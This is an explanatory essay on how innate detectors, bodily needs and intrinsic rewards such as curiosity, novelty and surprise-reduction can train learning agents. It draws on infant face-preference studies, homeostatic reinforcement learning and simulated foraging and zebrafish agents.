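The model assumes a face detector, and babies may not need labels to get one. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, describe a test of 24 babies who were on average 37 minutes old. An experimenter who didn't know which pattern was on the front slowly moved head-shaped boards in an arc around each baby. The babies' eyes followed a simple drawn face through 48 degrees, a face with scrambled features through 40 degrees and a blank board through 21 degrees. Most of the face's advantage over the blank board came from having any pattern at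 all, and arranging the features as a face added 8 degrees.

This result was puzzling because one-month-olds had shown no preference for faces in other experiments. Morton and Johnson found that the preference depended on the task. When babies simply looked at a picture, five-week-olds showed no preference and ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. When a rotating chair made them turn their heads to keep the picture in view, the five-week-olds followed the face furthest and the ten-week-olds followed all the pictures equally.

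A single mechanism that grows stronger with age cannot explain both results, so they proposed two. Conspec is present at birth and turns the baby towards anything laid out roughly like a face, perhaps just three high-contrast blobs where the eyes and mouth would be. Conlern learns what faces look like and, from about two months of age, influences where the baby looks. The idea came from research on imprinting in chicks.

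The mover detector sorts image patches into examples and non-examples, as a person attaching labels would, but Conspec guides learning differently. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) describes Conspec as biasing what reaches the developing cortex, so that it can be said to "tutor" Conlern. On this account, Conspec replaces the person who chooses the training pictures rather than the person who labels them, because the baby gathers its own pictures, like the robot whose detector turns its camera towards faces.

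A simpler explanation from critics is that newborns prefer faces because faces happen to suit their blurred vision, which picks up only large, high-contrast features. In a 1987 experiment that Morton and Johnson discuss, Kleiner broke images into striped patterns of different widths and recombined them. Newborns spent 69 per cent of their looking time on a face when the alternative had stripes of the same strengths in a different arrangement, so visibility alone doesn't explain the preference. But they showed no preference for the face's arrangement when the stripe strengths came from a lattice. A checkerboard designed to suit newborn vision also attracted babies far more than a drawn face did.

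Another explanation is that newborns prefer any shape with more features in its upper half. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes this preference at birth, and says it disappears by three months, leaving a preference for faces. But Johnson and colleagues point out that newborns prefer an upright face only if its features are dark on a light background, even though reversing the contrast leaves just as many features at the top. Real faces usually have this contrast when lit from above, because the eyes and mouth are in shadow. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, add that recordings of newborns' brain activity show no general preference for top-heavy patterns. They argue that a purely sensory explanation would need several filters working together.

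The dispute matters less for learning than for brain science, because several crude filters that together pick out faces in a baby's normal surroundings would do the same job as a dedicated face detector.

Fast learning after birth is also an unlikely explanation. In an earlier study of babies with a median age of nine minutes, the delivery staff wore partial face masks. Morton and Johnson found no sign that the preference grew with age over the first two days. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns* that fetuses turned more towards face-like arrangements of lights shone through the uterine wall than towards inverted ones. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes that critics have questioned the methods of earlier fetal research.

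Studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces conflict. In one, the monkeys still preferred faces to objects, but in another they took no interest in faces and did not develop the usual face areas in the cortex. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that the long deprivation may itself have disrupted development, and that an innate detector could lie below the cortex.

### Can a network learn about hands without a detector?

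Ullman and colleagues argued that concepts such as hands "do not emerge without domain-specific biases". Results from self-supervised networks have since weakened that claim. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained networks on video from head cameras worn by young children. They cut one child's video into 288-second episodes and trained a network to predict which episode each frame came from. The network learned to tell hands from feet about as well as one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

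In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used newer methods to train a model on 194 hours of one child's video. It reached about 70 per cent of the performance of a similar model trained on all of ImageNet, compared with about 19 per cent for an untrained network. Yuan, in *Beyond Learnability*, sees this result as challenging the idea that human learning needs innate constraints.

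These networks still needed labels at the end. To test the first one, the researchers froze it and trained a final layer on frames that people had labelled "hand" or "foot". The network had learned features that separate the two, but nothing in its training marked hands as more important than wallpaper. A mover detector could provide that signal, and with good features already in place it might need far fewer examples than the 2012 system did. A practical design could therefore use self-supervised learning for the features and an innate detector to choose the categories.

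### The value of an early concept

In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) studied a later stage, in which a simple concept helps a learner acquire a harder one. Their task is based on a well-known infant experiment. An actor moves to one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the network predicts whether the actor will go left or right. Animate actors, such as a girl or a dog, go to the same object in its new place, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, return to the old place.

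Two otherwise identical networks received descriptions of the scenes, but only one network's descriptions marked each actor as animate or inanimate. With 320 training examples, the network with the marker reached perfect accuracy within 100 passes through the data, while the plain network reached about 80 per cent after 1,000 passes. With four times as many examples, the plain network reached 87 per cent. In a longer version of the task with new actors, the network with the marker scored 100 per cent and the plain network scored 65 per cent.

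The experimenters supplied the marker, so this experiment doesn't show an innate detector replacing labels. The network had to learn what the marker implied, but the marker revealed the one fact about the actor that determined the answer. The network also received the marker for new actors, whereas the plain network had to infer their type from their behaviour. A further experiment, which gave the network each actor's goal, has the same weakness to a greater degree, because the goal is practically the answer.

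Another experiment comes closer to an instinct. Treger and Ullman added two opening frames in which animate actors moved by themselves and inanimate ones stayed still. One network first learned to classify actors from these frames using 320 examples, then used the result to reach near-perfect accuracy on the main task. A network that learned everything at once from the same frames scored about 60 per cent, rising to 85 per cent with its largest training set. The experimenters still supplied the correct classifications, but these depended only on whether the actor changed position, which an innate detector could easily check.

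They also gave a video version of the task to 200 adults and eight general-purpose models that handle both images and language. With animate actors, 75 per cent of the adults chose the expected outcome. The models identified which actors were animate with 98 per cent accuracy on average, but five of the eight scored between 35 and 53 per cent when predicting what animate actors would do. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37 per cent with animate actors and 94 per cent with inanimate ones, as it would if it mostly predicted a return to the old place in both cases. GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 84 and 85 per cent with animate actors, so a model can match adults on this task without being given a marker. However, such models learn from far more text and images than any infant encounters.

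## Can bodily needs alone train behaviour?

A bodily need gives an agent a reason to act, whereas an innate detector only picks out something such as a hand or a face. In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that needs such as hunger and thirst create a drive to satisfy them, and that animals repeat actions that have reduced that drive. A hungry rat that finds food after turning left in a maze becomes more likely to turn left again because eating reduces its hunger, so nobody has to mark the turn as correct.

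Drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but several findings counted against it. Well-fed rats still explore, and monkeys work at mechanical puzzles even when they get nothing for solving them. Animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. They don't find food injected into a vein rewarding, even though it reduces a need, and in some cases the same is true of food delivered straight to the stomach.

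*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) discusses a 1969 experiment that illustrates the problem. Thirsty birds had learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water into the mouth for some birds and through a tube into the stomach for others. The birds that could drink switched to the yellow key, but those with the tube never did, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

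Hull's theory also had trouble explaining why animals eat, drink and shiver before they have a deficit to correct, and why they will work for a light that only signals food.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin kept Hull's central idea and joined it to reinforcement learning. They describe the body by a list of internal quantities, $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$, which might include blood sugar and temperature. Each has a target, and the targets together form $H^*$. The drive is a distance between the two:

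$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\big|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ set the shape of the drive. If both are 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The battery rule of the robot in the flat is the simplest case, with one need and both exponents equal to 1. Below the target, ten points of charge earn 10 whether the battery is nearly empty or nearly full. Squaring the deviation ($n = 2$, $m = 1$) makes the reward depend on how large the need is. With a target of 100 and a meal worth 20 units:

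| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

A meal of 20 gives three times as much reward at a level of 60 as at 80. Starting from 60, a meal of 20 gives a reward of 1,200 and a meal of 40 gives 1,600, but a meal of 60 overshoots the target and gives only 1,200. Earlier models that multiplied hunger by meal size had no such peak, so experiments could distinguish them from this one.

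The squared drive also makes the agent cautious. At a level of 60, a guaranteed meal of 20 units gives a reward of 1,200. A gamble with equal chances of 40 units and nothing supplies the same amount of food on average, but its average reward is only 800.

### Why starving first doesn't pay

Since a meal is worth more to a hungry animal, an agent might seem to gain by making itself hungry and then eating. The formula rules this out, because getting hungrier raises the drive and so carries a negative reward. To see the effect over time, write $D_t$ for $D(H_t)$ and add up the discounted rewards:

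$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Each later drive appears twice. $D_1$ appears once with a factor of $-1$ and once with $+\gamma$, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. $D_2$ leaves $-\gamma(1-\gamma)D_2$, and so on. The total is therefore

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive, $D_0$, so it can collect more reward only by reducing the sum of later drives, which means keeping the body close to its targets. Maximising reward and maintaining homeostasis are therefore the same task for any discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

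An agent at 80 with $\gamma = 0.9$ earns 400 if it eats one meal now and stays at 100. If it first starves down to 60 and then eats two meals, it earns −1,200, then 1,200, then 400. After discounting, these add up to −1,200 + 1,080 + 324 = 204, which is 196 less than it earns by eating now.

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the penalty disappears. The two plans then earn exactly 400 each, because everything cancels except the starting and final drives. An agent could starve all day and lose no reward if it ate before the day ended. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over hills in which only the starting and finishing heights count.

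They overstate the result when they use it to explain why animals discount the future at all. An agent that instead received a penalty equal to its current drive at every step would stay near its targets even without discounting. Discounting also gives little protection when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At 0.99, the agent loses only about 20 of the 400 points by taking the same detour. Still, the fall in drive seems to be a good signal to learn from. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier work and found that this one performed best.

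The equation describes the best possible behaviour, which a learner may not find. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train agents on a grid puzzle in which they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received one reward for solving the puzzle and another for relieving three steadily growing artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. An agent could repeatedly relieve the need to pick things up by dropping the key and grabbing it again, but by the equation above it could never gain more from its needs than its starting drive of 0.75.

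When each need grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 training runs ended in repeated pick-ups or similar cycles, compared with none at 1/160. In a group whose needs grew even faster, two of the three needs stayed near their maximum, and the rewards from all three added up to less than −1. In a second puzzle, agents also began repeating pick-ups, but nearly all of them later stopped.

Metoyer then gave the agents in the first puzzle an action that instantly reset all their needs to zero. They learned to solve the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. The best policy would have used the reset once or twice and still solved the puzzle. In one of the settings, the agents solved it in all 20 runs when each reset carried a penalty of 0.1. A limit on the total reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore a shortcut, at least with this training method.

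### Taste, temperature and thirst

To account for saccharin and stomach tubes, Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a mouthful will change the body, and computes the reward from this estimate before digestion. Saccharin is then rewarding because it tastes like a source of energy, even though it provides none. Water that goes straight to the stomach isn't tasted, so the estimate is zero and the animal learns nothing from it.

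A simulated agent with this rule behaved like the birds. It learned to peck the yellow key only if the water went into its mouth, and pecked less as its thirst fell. The rule also matches a finding that animals stop seeking water after a certain total amount, regardless of how much comes through the tube, because all the water affects the body's actual level.

The estimate weakens the guarantee, though. Suppose an agent at 60 sips a drink that tastes like 20 units of food but contains none. Each sip gives a reward of 1,200 but leaves the agent at 60, so it can collect the reward indefinitely. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their result holds only if the estimates are right on average.

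In one model of bodily needs, very palatable food adds a fixed bonus $T$ to the reward. If the drive is the squared distance from a target level, this has the same effect as raising the target by $T/(2K)$, where $K$ is the amount the food actually supplies. With a target of 100 and a bonus of 400 for a 20-unit meal, the agent will maintain a level of 110. The simulated agents did overeat in this way.

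The brain learns from a fluid's effects after absorption as well as from its taste. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues describes experiments in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

The model's account of anticipation is more convincing, because it follows from the reward without extra assumptions. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. In an earlier experiment, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early reduced the total deviation.

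A further simulation addresses the problem that an animal cannot learn to avoid a fatal state by dying in it. The agent started 30 units from its target and could move one unit up or down at a time. It moved at random at first, but each step away from the target carried a small punishment, which made it less likely to repeat that step. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the target. Among 100,000 such agents, the farthest reached 61 units. This is reassuring only if no fatal state lies closer than that and the agent can always step back, which a robot with a flat battery cannot do.

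### Learning to forage

The agents in these simulations chose among a few abstract actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has since extended the method to simulated bodies. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints in a walled arena containing ten red and ten blue food balls. The animal had one internal level for each colour, with a target of 0. In the basic version, both levels fell by 0.00015 at every step, and eating a ball raised the matching level by 0.1. The animal died if either level left the range from −1 to 1.

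The animal chose the forces on its joints 20 times a second. If it started at its targets and never ate, it would die after about five and a half minutes. Its reward was 100 times the fall in the sum of the squared deviations from those targets. It learned to move around the arena, find food and favour the colour it lacked, although no one had rewarded it for walking or reaching a ball.

The reward also included small penalties for tilting the torso and using force, so it was not purely bodily. The penalty for force resembles a need to save energy, but the penalty for tilting comes from an engineer's knowledge of how to walk. Training also took up to 150 million steps, or about 87 days of simulated life, and the animal started again each time it died, whereas real animals have to learn to feed themselves without dying.

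A need can also teach an agent how to search. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, Yoshida (2025) gave an agent one energy level and three places to look for food. Only one place had food at any time, and the food moved with a probability of 1 per cent. Looking in the right place produced food 90 per cent of the time. The agent lost 0.05 units of energy per step and gained 0.12 from each meal. Starting at its target energy level, it would last about 20 steps without food. Choosing places at random would bring in only 0.036 units per step on average, so the agent would starve.

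An agent that sensed only its current energy level didn't survive for long. An agent that also had a memory and sensed its own last action survived longer. It learned to keep eating from one place until the food stopped and then try the others. After training, it could follow the food using its memory, without further changes to its network's parameters. A comparison agent that also received the reward as an input learned faster still, and quickly reached the maximum lifetime of 2,000 steps.

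### Several needs at once

Real bodies have many needs, and the way drive is calculated determines whether those needs interfere with each other. Suppose an animal is 30 units short of food and 40 short of water. If drive is the straight-line distance from having no deficits, it equals $\sqrt{30^2 + 40^2} = 50$. A meal that removes the whole food deficit lowers the drive to 40, for a reward of 10. Without the thirst, the reward would have been 30.

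The result fits evidence that one need can suppress interest in another. Keramati and Gutkin mention that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. If the drive were the sum of the squared deviations, the meal would earn 900 with or without the thirst. They therefore choose exponents with $n > m > 1$, which make a meal more valuable to a hungrier animal and less valuable to a thirstier one. The choice is reasonable, but they picked the exponents to fit known behaviour.

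Brain recordings support a link between particular needs and particular rewards. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) measured the activity of dopamine neurons, which help animals learn from signals of reward. Overlapping groups of these neurons responded to signals for food and for water. Stimulating neurons that promote hunger increased the responses to food signals but not to water signals.

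Sometimes an animal can't satisfy all its needs because the available food has the wrong mixture of nutrients. For example, it might need 100 units each of two nutrients but have only a food with three parts of one to one part of the other. Biologists have found three kinds of compromise:

| Rule | First nutrient | Second nutrient |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to both targets | 120 | 40 |
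| Make the excess equal to the shortfall | 150 | 50 |
| Satisfy the second need and ignore the first | 300 | 100 |

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues reproduced all three patterns in their four-legged animal by changing how its body processed nutrients while keeping the same reward formula. The first pattern appeared when the two nutrient levels were independent, the second when a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a lack of the other, and the third when the body discarded any excess of one nutrient. They could also shift the animal from the first pattern towards the third by giving one need up to 16 times the weight of the other.

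A weakness of these tests is that learning had stopped by then and the statistics included only animals that survived the 8,000 steps. When balls of both colours had the same contents, mostly the red nutrient, animals that lacked the blue nutrient kept eating blue balls and built up a large excess of the red one. They had learned which colour to look for and couldn't revise this when the contents changed.

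An agent with several needs also has to decide which to monitor. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, using a grid of 36 squares with two food and two water squares. Neglecting hunger or thirst was fatal, while standing on water gradually suffocated the agent, which was unpleasant but not fatal. The agent's internal sensors were unreliable, and it had a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among them. If it divided the accuracy evenly, each reading was correct 65 per cent of the time. It could instead raise one sensor to 90 per cent, which lowered the rest to about 57 per cent.

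Agents that focused their accuracy on whichever need seemed most urgent survived to the end of 41 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for agents that spread it evenly across needs. Focusing on the least urgent need did worse than spreading it evenly. Even a planner that knew exactly how the environment worked survived only about 66 per cent of the time. The agents used active inference, planning actions that they expected to bring their bodies close to a preferred state. They didn't learn from rewards, so the experiment shows that urgency is useful for directing attention, but not that a reinforcement-learning agent would discover this by itself.

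Another approach gives each need its own learner, and the learners compete to choose the next action. Work by Zack Dulberg and others, described in the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, suggests that this makes learning more efficient in complicated environments. It may also help with the problem in Metoyer's puzzle, where agents repeatedly relieved one need and neglected the other two, because each neglected need would have its own learner competing for control.

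### Needs that lie far ahead

A homeostatic agent can accept discomfort now to avoid more of it later. The review gives the example of fever, which moves the body away from its temperature target but helps it fight infection. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated foragers minimised a combination of unmet needs and the effort of moving, and planned ahead when resources were sparse.

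Discounting limits how far ahead bodily needs can train an agent to plan. If an agent acts 20 times a second and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a fall in drive one minute from now counts for about six millionths as much as the same fall now. A larger $\gamma$ extends the horizon, but it also weakens the penalty for letting needs grow in the meantime. Learned signals can help when the same problem recurs, as with the daily alcohol injections, but they can't help a young squirrel prepare for its first winter, because it has never experienced the hunger that its stores will prevent. It needs some other instinct, such as an evolved urge to hoard.

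Some behaviour serves no bodily need, even in the long run. Keramati and Gutkin point out that evolution favours survival mainly as a means to reproduction, and that parents may sacrifice themselves for their young. Their theory covers only rewards tied to something the body regulates, so social rewards and the appeal of novelty remain open problems.

### Idleness once the body is satisfied

When every bodily level is at its target, the drive is zero, and the agent can do no better than keep it there. If its body used no energy, it would have no reason to move again. In practice its levels drop and it has to eat, but between meals the reward gives it no reason to act. Yoshida's food-searching agent even received a small penalty for every action except resting.

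A well-fed rat may still explore partly because doing so can be useful later, since an animal that knows several food sources is safer if one disappears. An agent could learn this habit if its food often moved and it had many lives to learn from. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024) suggests a similar design, in which active exploration would come from combining homeostasis with a network that adapts to new environments through its memory. But where food is always close by, a homeostatic agent has no reason to look further, and it will not learn skills it doesn't yet need.

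Designers can add curiosity as a separate drive or treat exploration as one more need. Metoyer gave agents a single need, for new views, along with the usual reward for solving the puzzle. Agents solved it in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster. Agents that received a small bonus for novelty instead of the need solved it in 17 of 20. The slow version probably did worse than the bonus partly because about five new views satisfied the need, and further exploration then earned very little.

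## What do curiosity and the drive for control produce on their own?

Once an agent has met its bodily needs, curiosity or a drive for control can give it something else to do. Engineers mostly use such drives as an addition to a task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual form:

$$r_t = r^e_t + \eta_t\, r^i_t$$

Here $r^e$ is the external reward, $r^i$ is the intrinsic reward, and the weight $\eta$ can shrink over time. Without $r^e$, the agent has only its built-in drive, and its behavior depends heavily on the formula for $r^i$.

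### Seeking what the agent cannot predict

In the simplest form of curiosity, the agent earns a reward whenever its world model is wrong:

$$r_t = -\log_2 p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the world model gave to what actually happened. Suppose the robot in the flat is 90 per cent sure that a door is shut. If it is shut, the reward is 0.15 bits, and if it is open, the reward is 3.3 bits. As the world model improves, familiar events give less reward, so the agent has to look for it elsewhere. With camera images, the reward is usually the squared distance between the predicted and actual features of the next image.

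This reward can produce something like play. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated agent in a room 10 metres square with one or two objects. The agent could drive, turn, and push or twist any object in view within 2 metres. Its world model predicted which action the agent had taken by comparing the images before and after. A second network, the self-model, predicted the world model's errors over the next several steps for any action the agent might take. The agent favoured the actions with the largest predicted errors.

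At first the agent mostly drove around, and its prediction errors fell as it learned how its own movement changed the view. The errors rose again when it turned to the objects, which were harder to predict. It ended up with an object in view and within reach in about 60 per cent of frames, compared with 0.4 per cent for an agent that had the same world model but acted at random. When the room held two objects, the agent gathered both and played with them together if its self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, but never if it predicted only five.

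The agent's visual features were also useful for other tasks. Haber and colleagues used labelled images to train a classifier on them, and it identified which of 16 shapes was in view 28.5 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on the features of the agent that had acted at random was right 12.3 per cent of the time.

A similar reward failed in a more complicated body. In an April 2026 talk, Reece Keller of Carnegie Mellon University showed a simulated swimmer that twitched its joints on the spot and never went near a ball it could have played with. The twitching alone produced enough prediction error to sustain the reward. Haber's agent controlled its own movement with two numbers and soon learned to predict the results, which is probably why it moved on to the objects. A body with several joints can move in many more ways, so learning to predict its movements takes much longer.

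Random noise causes a more basic problem. If someone leaves a television tuned to static in the flat, no world model can predict the next image, so the robot can collect a high reward indefinitely by watching the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, but it can also occur without a television. Haber and colleagues point out that when their agent presses an object into the floor, the object stays still however hard the agent pushes, so the images don't contain enough information to work out the force, and the error never goes away.

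One remedy is to have the agent predict only the image features that help reveal its own actions, which should leave out static. Haber and colleagues tried this with a second agent but were not sure it fully solved the problem. That agent also played less, with an object within reach in only 12.8 per cent of frames.

Prediction error works better in video games, probably because progress usually brings new scenes. Keller also showed an agent that got through the early levels of a Mario game without access to the score. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023) trained an agent on 18 Atari games using only the difference between what its world model predicted and what it then observed. The agent outperformed earlier methods in many of the games.

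### Rewarding what the agent learns

A better way to deal with noise is to reward changes in the world model rather than its errors. Information gain measures how far an observation shifts the model's probabilities:

$$r_t = \sum_{s'} \hat P_{\text{new}}(s')\,\log_2 \frac{\hat P_{\text{new}}(s')}{\hat P_{\text{old}}(s')}$$

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, use this reward with a world model that simply counts. If the agent has tried an action $C$ times, $C_{s'}$ of those tries led to $s'$, and there are $N$ possible outcomes, the model's estimate is

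$$\hat P(s') = \frac{C_{s'} + 1/N}{C + 1}$$

Suppose the robot has a button that turns a screen black or white at random. Before the first press, the model gives each colour a probability of 0.5. If the screen turns white, the estimate for white rises to 0.75. After 50 black and 50 white results, one more white result raises that estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.505.

| Press | Surprise | Information gain |
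|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| 101st, after 50 of each colour | 1 bit | 0.00007 bits |

A surprise-seeking robot would press the button forever, but a robot that seeks information would soon get almost nothing from it.

Large neural networks can't compute information gain cheaply, so researchers use approximations. Learning progress compares the current world model with an older copy of itself:

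$$r_t = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

If the older copy gives an event a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.9, the reward is 0.85 bits. For the random screen, both give 0.5, so the reward is zero.

Disagreement trains several world models from different random parameters and uses the variance of their predictions as the reward. If five models predict that a ball will stop after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, the variance is 2. After enough training on balls, their predictions converge and the reward disappears. For static, the predictions also converge, because each model learns to predict the same average grey.

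The robot's visit counter rewards novelty, but it doesn't work with camera images. Random network distillation gets around this with a network $g$ whose random parameters never change, and a second network $\hat g$ that learns to copy its output:

$$r_t = \lVert g(s_t) - \hat g(s_t) \rVert^2$$

The copy is accurate for images similar to the training images, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar scene. If the robot has seen a hundred views of the hall and none of the bathroom, its first view of the bathroom gets a larger reward than another view of the hall.

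Noise can still attract an agent that seeks novelty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a small environment in which an agent can either carry out an inspection or keep a random display running. The agent gets a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for each observation, where $N$ is the number of times it has made that observation. The inspection leads to few different observations, while the display keeps producing several kinds. Over a long enough period, the agent therefore earns more from the display, although watching it teaches the agent nothing about the world.

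### Six drives in the same worlds

Gruaz and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated worlds with a common structure. A typical world had 100 locations, including four rooms of 16 locations each. In one class of worlds, one room was easy to enter but hard to leave, another had many one-way exits to distant places, a third made the results of actions partly random, and the fourth was ordinary. The agents remembered everything they saw and used their world models to plan.

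Agents that sought surprise spent much of their time in the random room. Those that sought information explored effectively until they had little left to learn, and then their behaviour became increasingly random because the reward had almost disappeared. Those that sought novelty kept moving around and visited every location about equally often.

Across 135 classes of worlds, information gain was best for finding every location and for building an accurate world model, while novelty was best for visiting locations evenly. An agent that sought both did nearly as well as the best specialist on every measure. Agents that sought both also reached a hidden external reward quickly, even when it appeared unannounced after 2,000 steps.

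The shape of the world mattered as much as the drive. Novelty-seeking agents did very well when the locations formed a single line, but were among the worst at finding new locations when the paths branched a lot. They tended to head for places they had seldom visited, so they missed untried paths nearby. The results come from small worlds and agents with perfect memories, and Gruaz and colleagues leave open how memory limits would change them.

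### Reducing surprise

An agent can also have the opposite drive and prefer familiar situations. The idea comes from the neuroscientific theory that organisms seek stable surroundings and learn to control them. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

$$r_t = \log p_t(s_{t+1})$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the new situation, estimated from everything the agent has met so far in the episode. This is the novelty reward of Gruaz and colleagues with its sign reversed. If the robot has spent 90 per cent of its time in a dark cupboard and 5 per cent in the kitchen, staying in the cupboard scores −0.15 bits and going to the kitchen scores −4.3. The robot will therefore stay in the cupboard, and researchers call this the dark-room problem.

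The drive for control is more useful in environments that change on their own. In the video game *Tetris*, pieces keep falling, and an agent can keep the board in a familiar state only by clearing rows. Agents that minimised surprise learned to survive to the 200-step limit, and they learned better from this reward than from the game's own. In another game, where butterflies moved at random, the agents caught them, which made the scene more predictable. But in a maze where nothing moved, they stood still. Agents that maximised surprise found the goal of the maze but left the butterflies alone.

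Hugessen and colleagues therefore built an agent that chooses between the two drives. Before training, it acts at random for a while and measures the entropy $H_{\text{rand}}$ of the situations it meets, which is a measure of how varied they are. It then picks one drive for each episode and gives that choice a score:

$$f = \left| \frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}} \right|$$

Suppose $H_{\text{rand}}$ is 10. If seeking surprise raises the entropy to 14, the score is 0.4, and if reducing surprise lowers it to 9, the score is 0.1. The agent will increasingly choose to seek surprise because it has more influence over the entropy in that direction.

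The agent chose to seek surprise in the maze and to reduce it in *Tetris*. On the large butterfly map, it chose to reduce surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On the small map, where random movement caught most of the butterflies, it chose to seek surprise and avoided them. Its rule is therefore to pick the drive that makes the biggest difference compared with acting at random, which may not be the one a person would find useful.

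The researchers also tested five simplified Atari games that they had not designed for the purpose. In *Freeway* and *Breakout*, the agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's points. In *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, agents that played for points encountered about as much variety as agents that acted at random, so controlling entropy gave little guidance on how to play.

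### An animal that gives up and tries again

A reward that fades is an advantage for an agent that explores in order to learn. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends that curiosity disappear once the agent understands how its surroundings work. But a fading reward is a drawback in a model of an animal, because no behaviour stays rewarding long enough to become stable. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*.

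Researchers modelled a 2019 experiment on larval zebrafish. An apparatus held each fish's head still while drifting stripes made it look as if a current were carrying the fish backwards. When the experimenters disconnected the fish's tail movements from the display, swimming no longer changed what the fish saw. The fish struggled, gave up, and tried again after a while.

The simulated fish was a chain of six segments with five motors and a camera. It first swam freely and learned a world model, which the researchers then froze as a record of how water normally behaves. Next they fixed its head in place, and it began to learn a second world model. The mismatch $\epsilon_t$ is the distance between the predictions of the two models, and the reward depends on how much it departs from its recent average $\hat\epsilon_t$:

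$$r_t = \lvert \hat\epsilon_t - \epsilon_t \rvert$$

When the fish swims, the old model predicts that the view will change and the new one predicts that it won't, so the mismatch might be 4. When it rests, the models agree and the mismatch is close to 0. After a long stretch of swimming, the average mismatch is near 4, so resting gives a reward of about 4. After a long rest, the average is near 0, so swimming gives a reward of about 4. The agent is therefore rewarded for switching between the two, and this reward doesn't fade because the old model never changes.

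Agents with this drive learned to alternate between swimming and resting within 10 million steps. Agents driven by prediction error, random network distillation, disagreement or learning progress all settled into constant swimming or rest. To compare the agent with 11 real fish, the researchers correlated the force in its joints with signals from the fish's tail nerves around each switch. They also paired every recorded brain cell with the single artificial unit whose activity was most similar. In this second test, the units of the agent with the new drive explained nearly all the variation that one fish's brain could explain in another's, although the agent had never trained on brain recordings.

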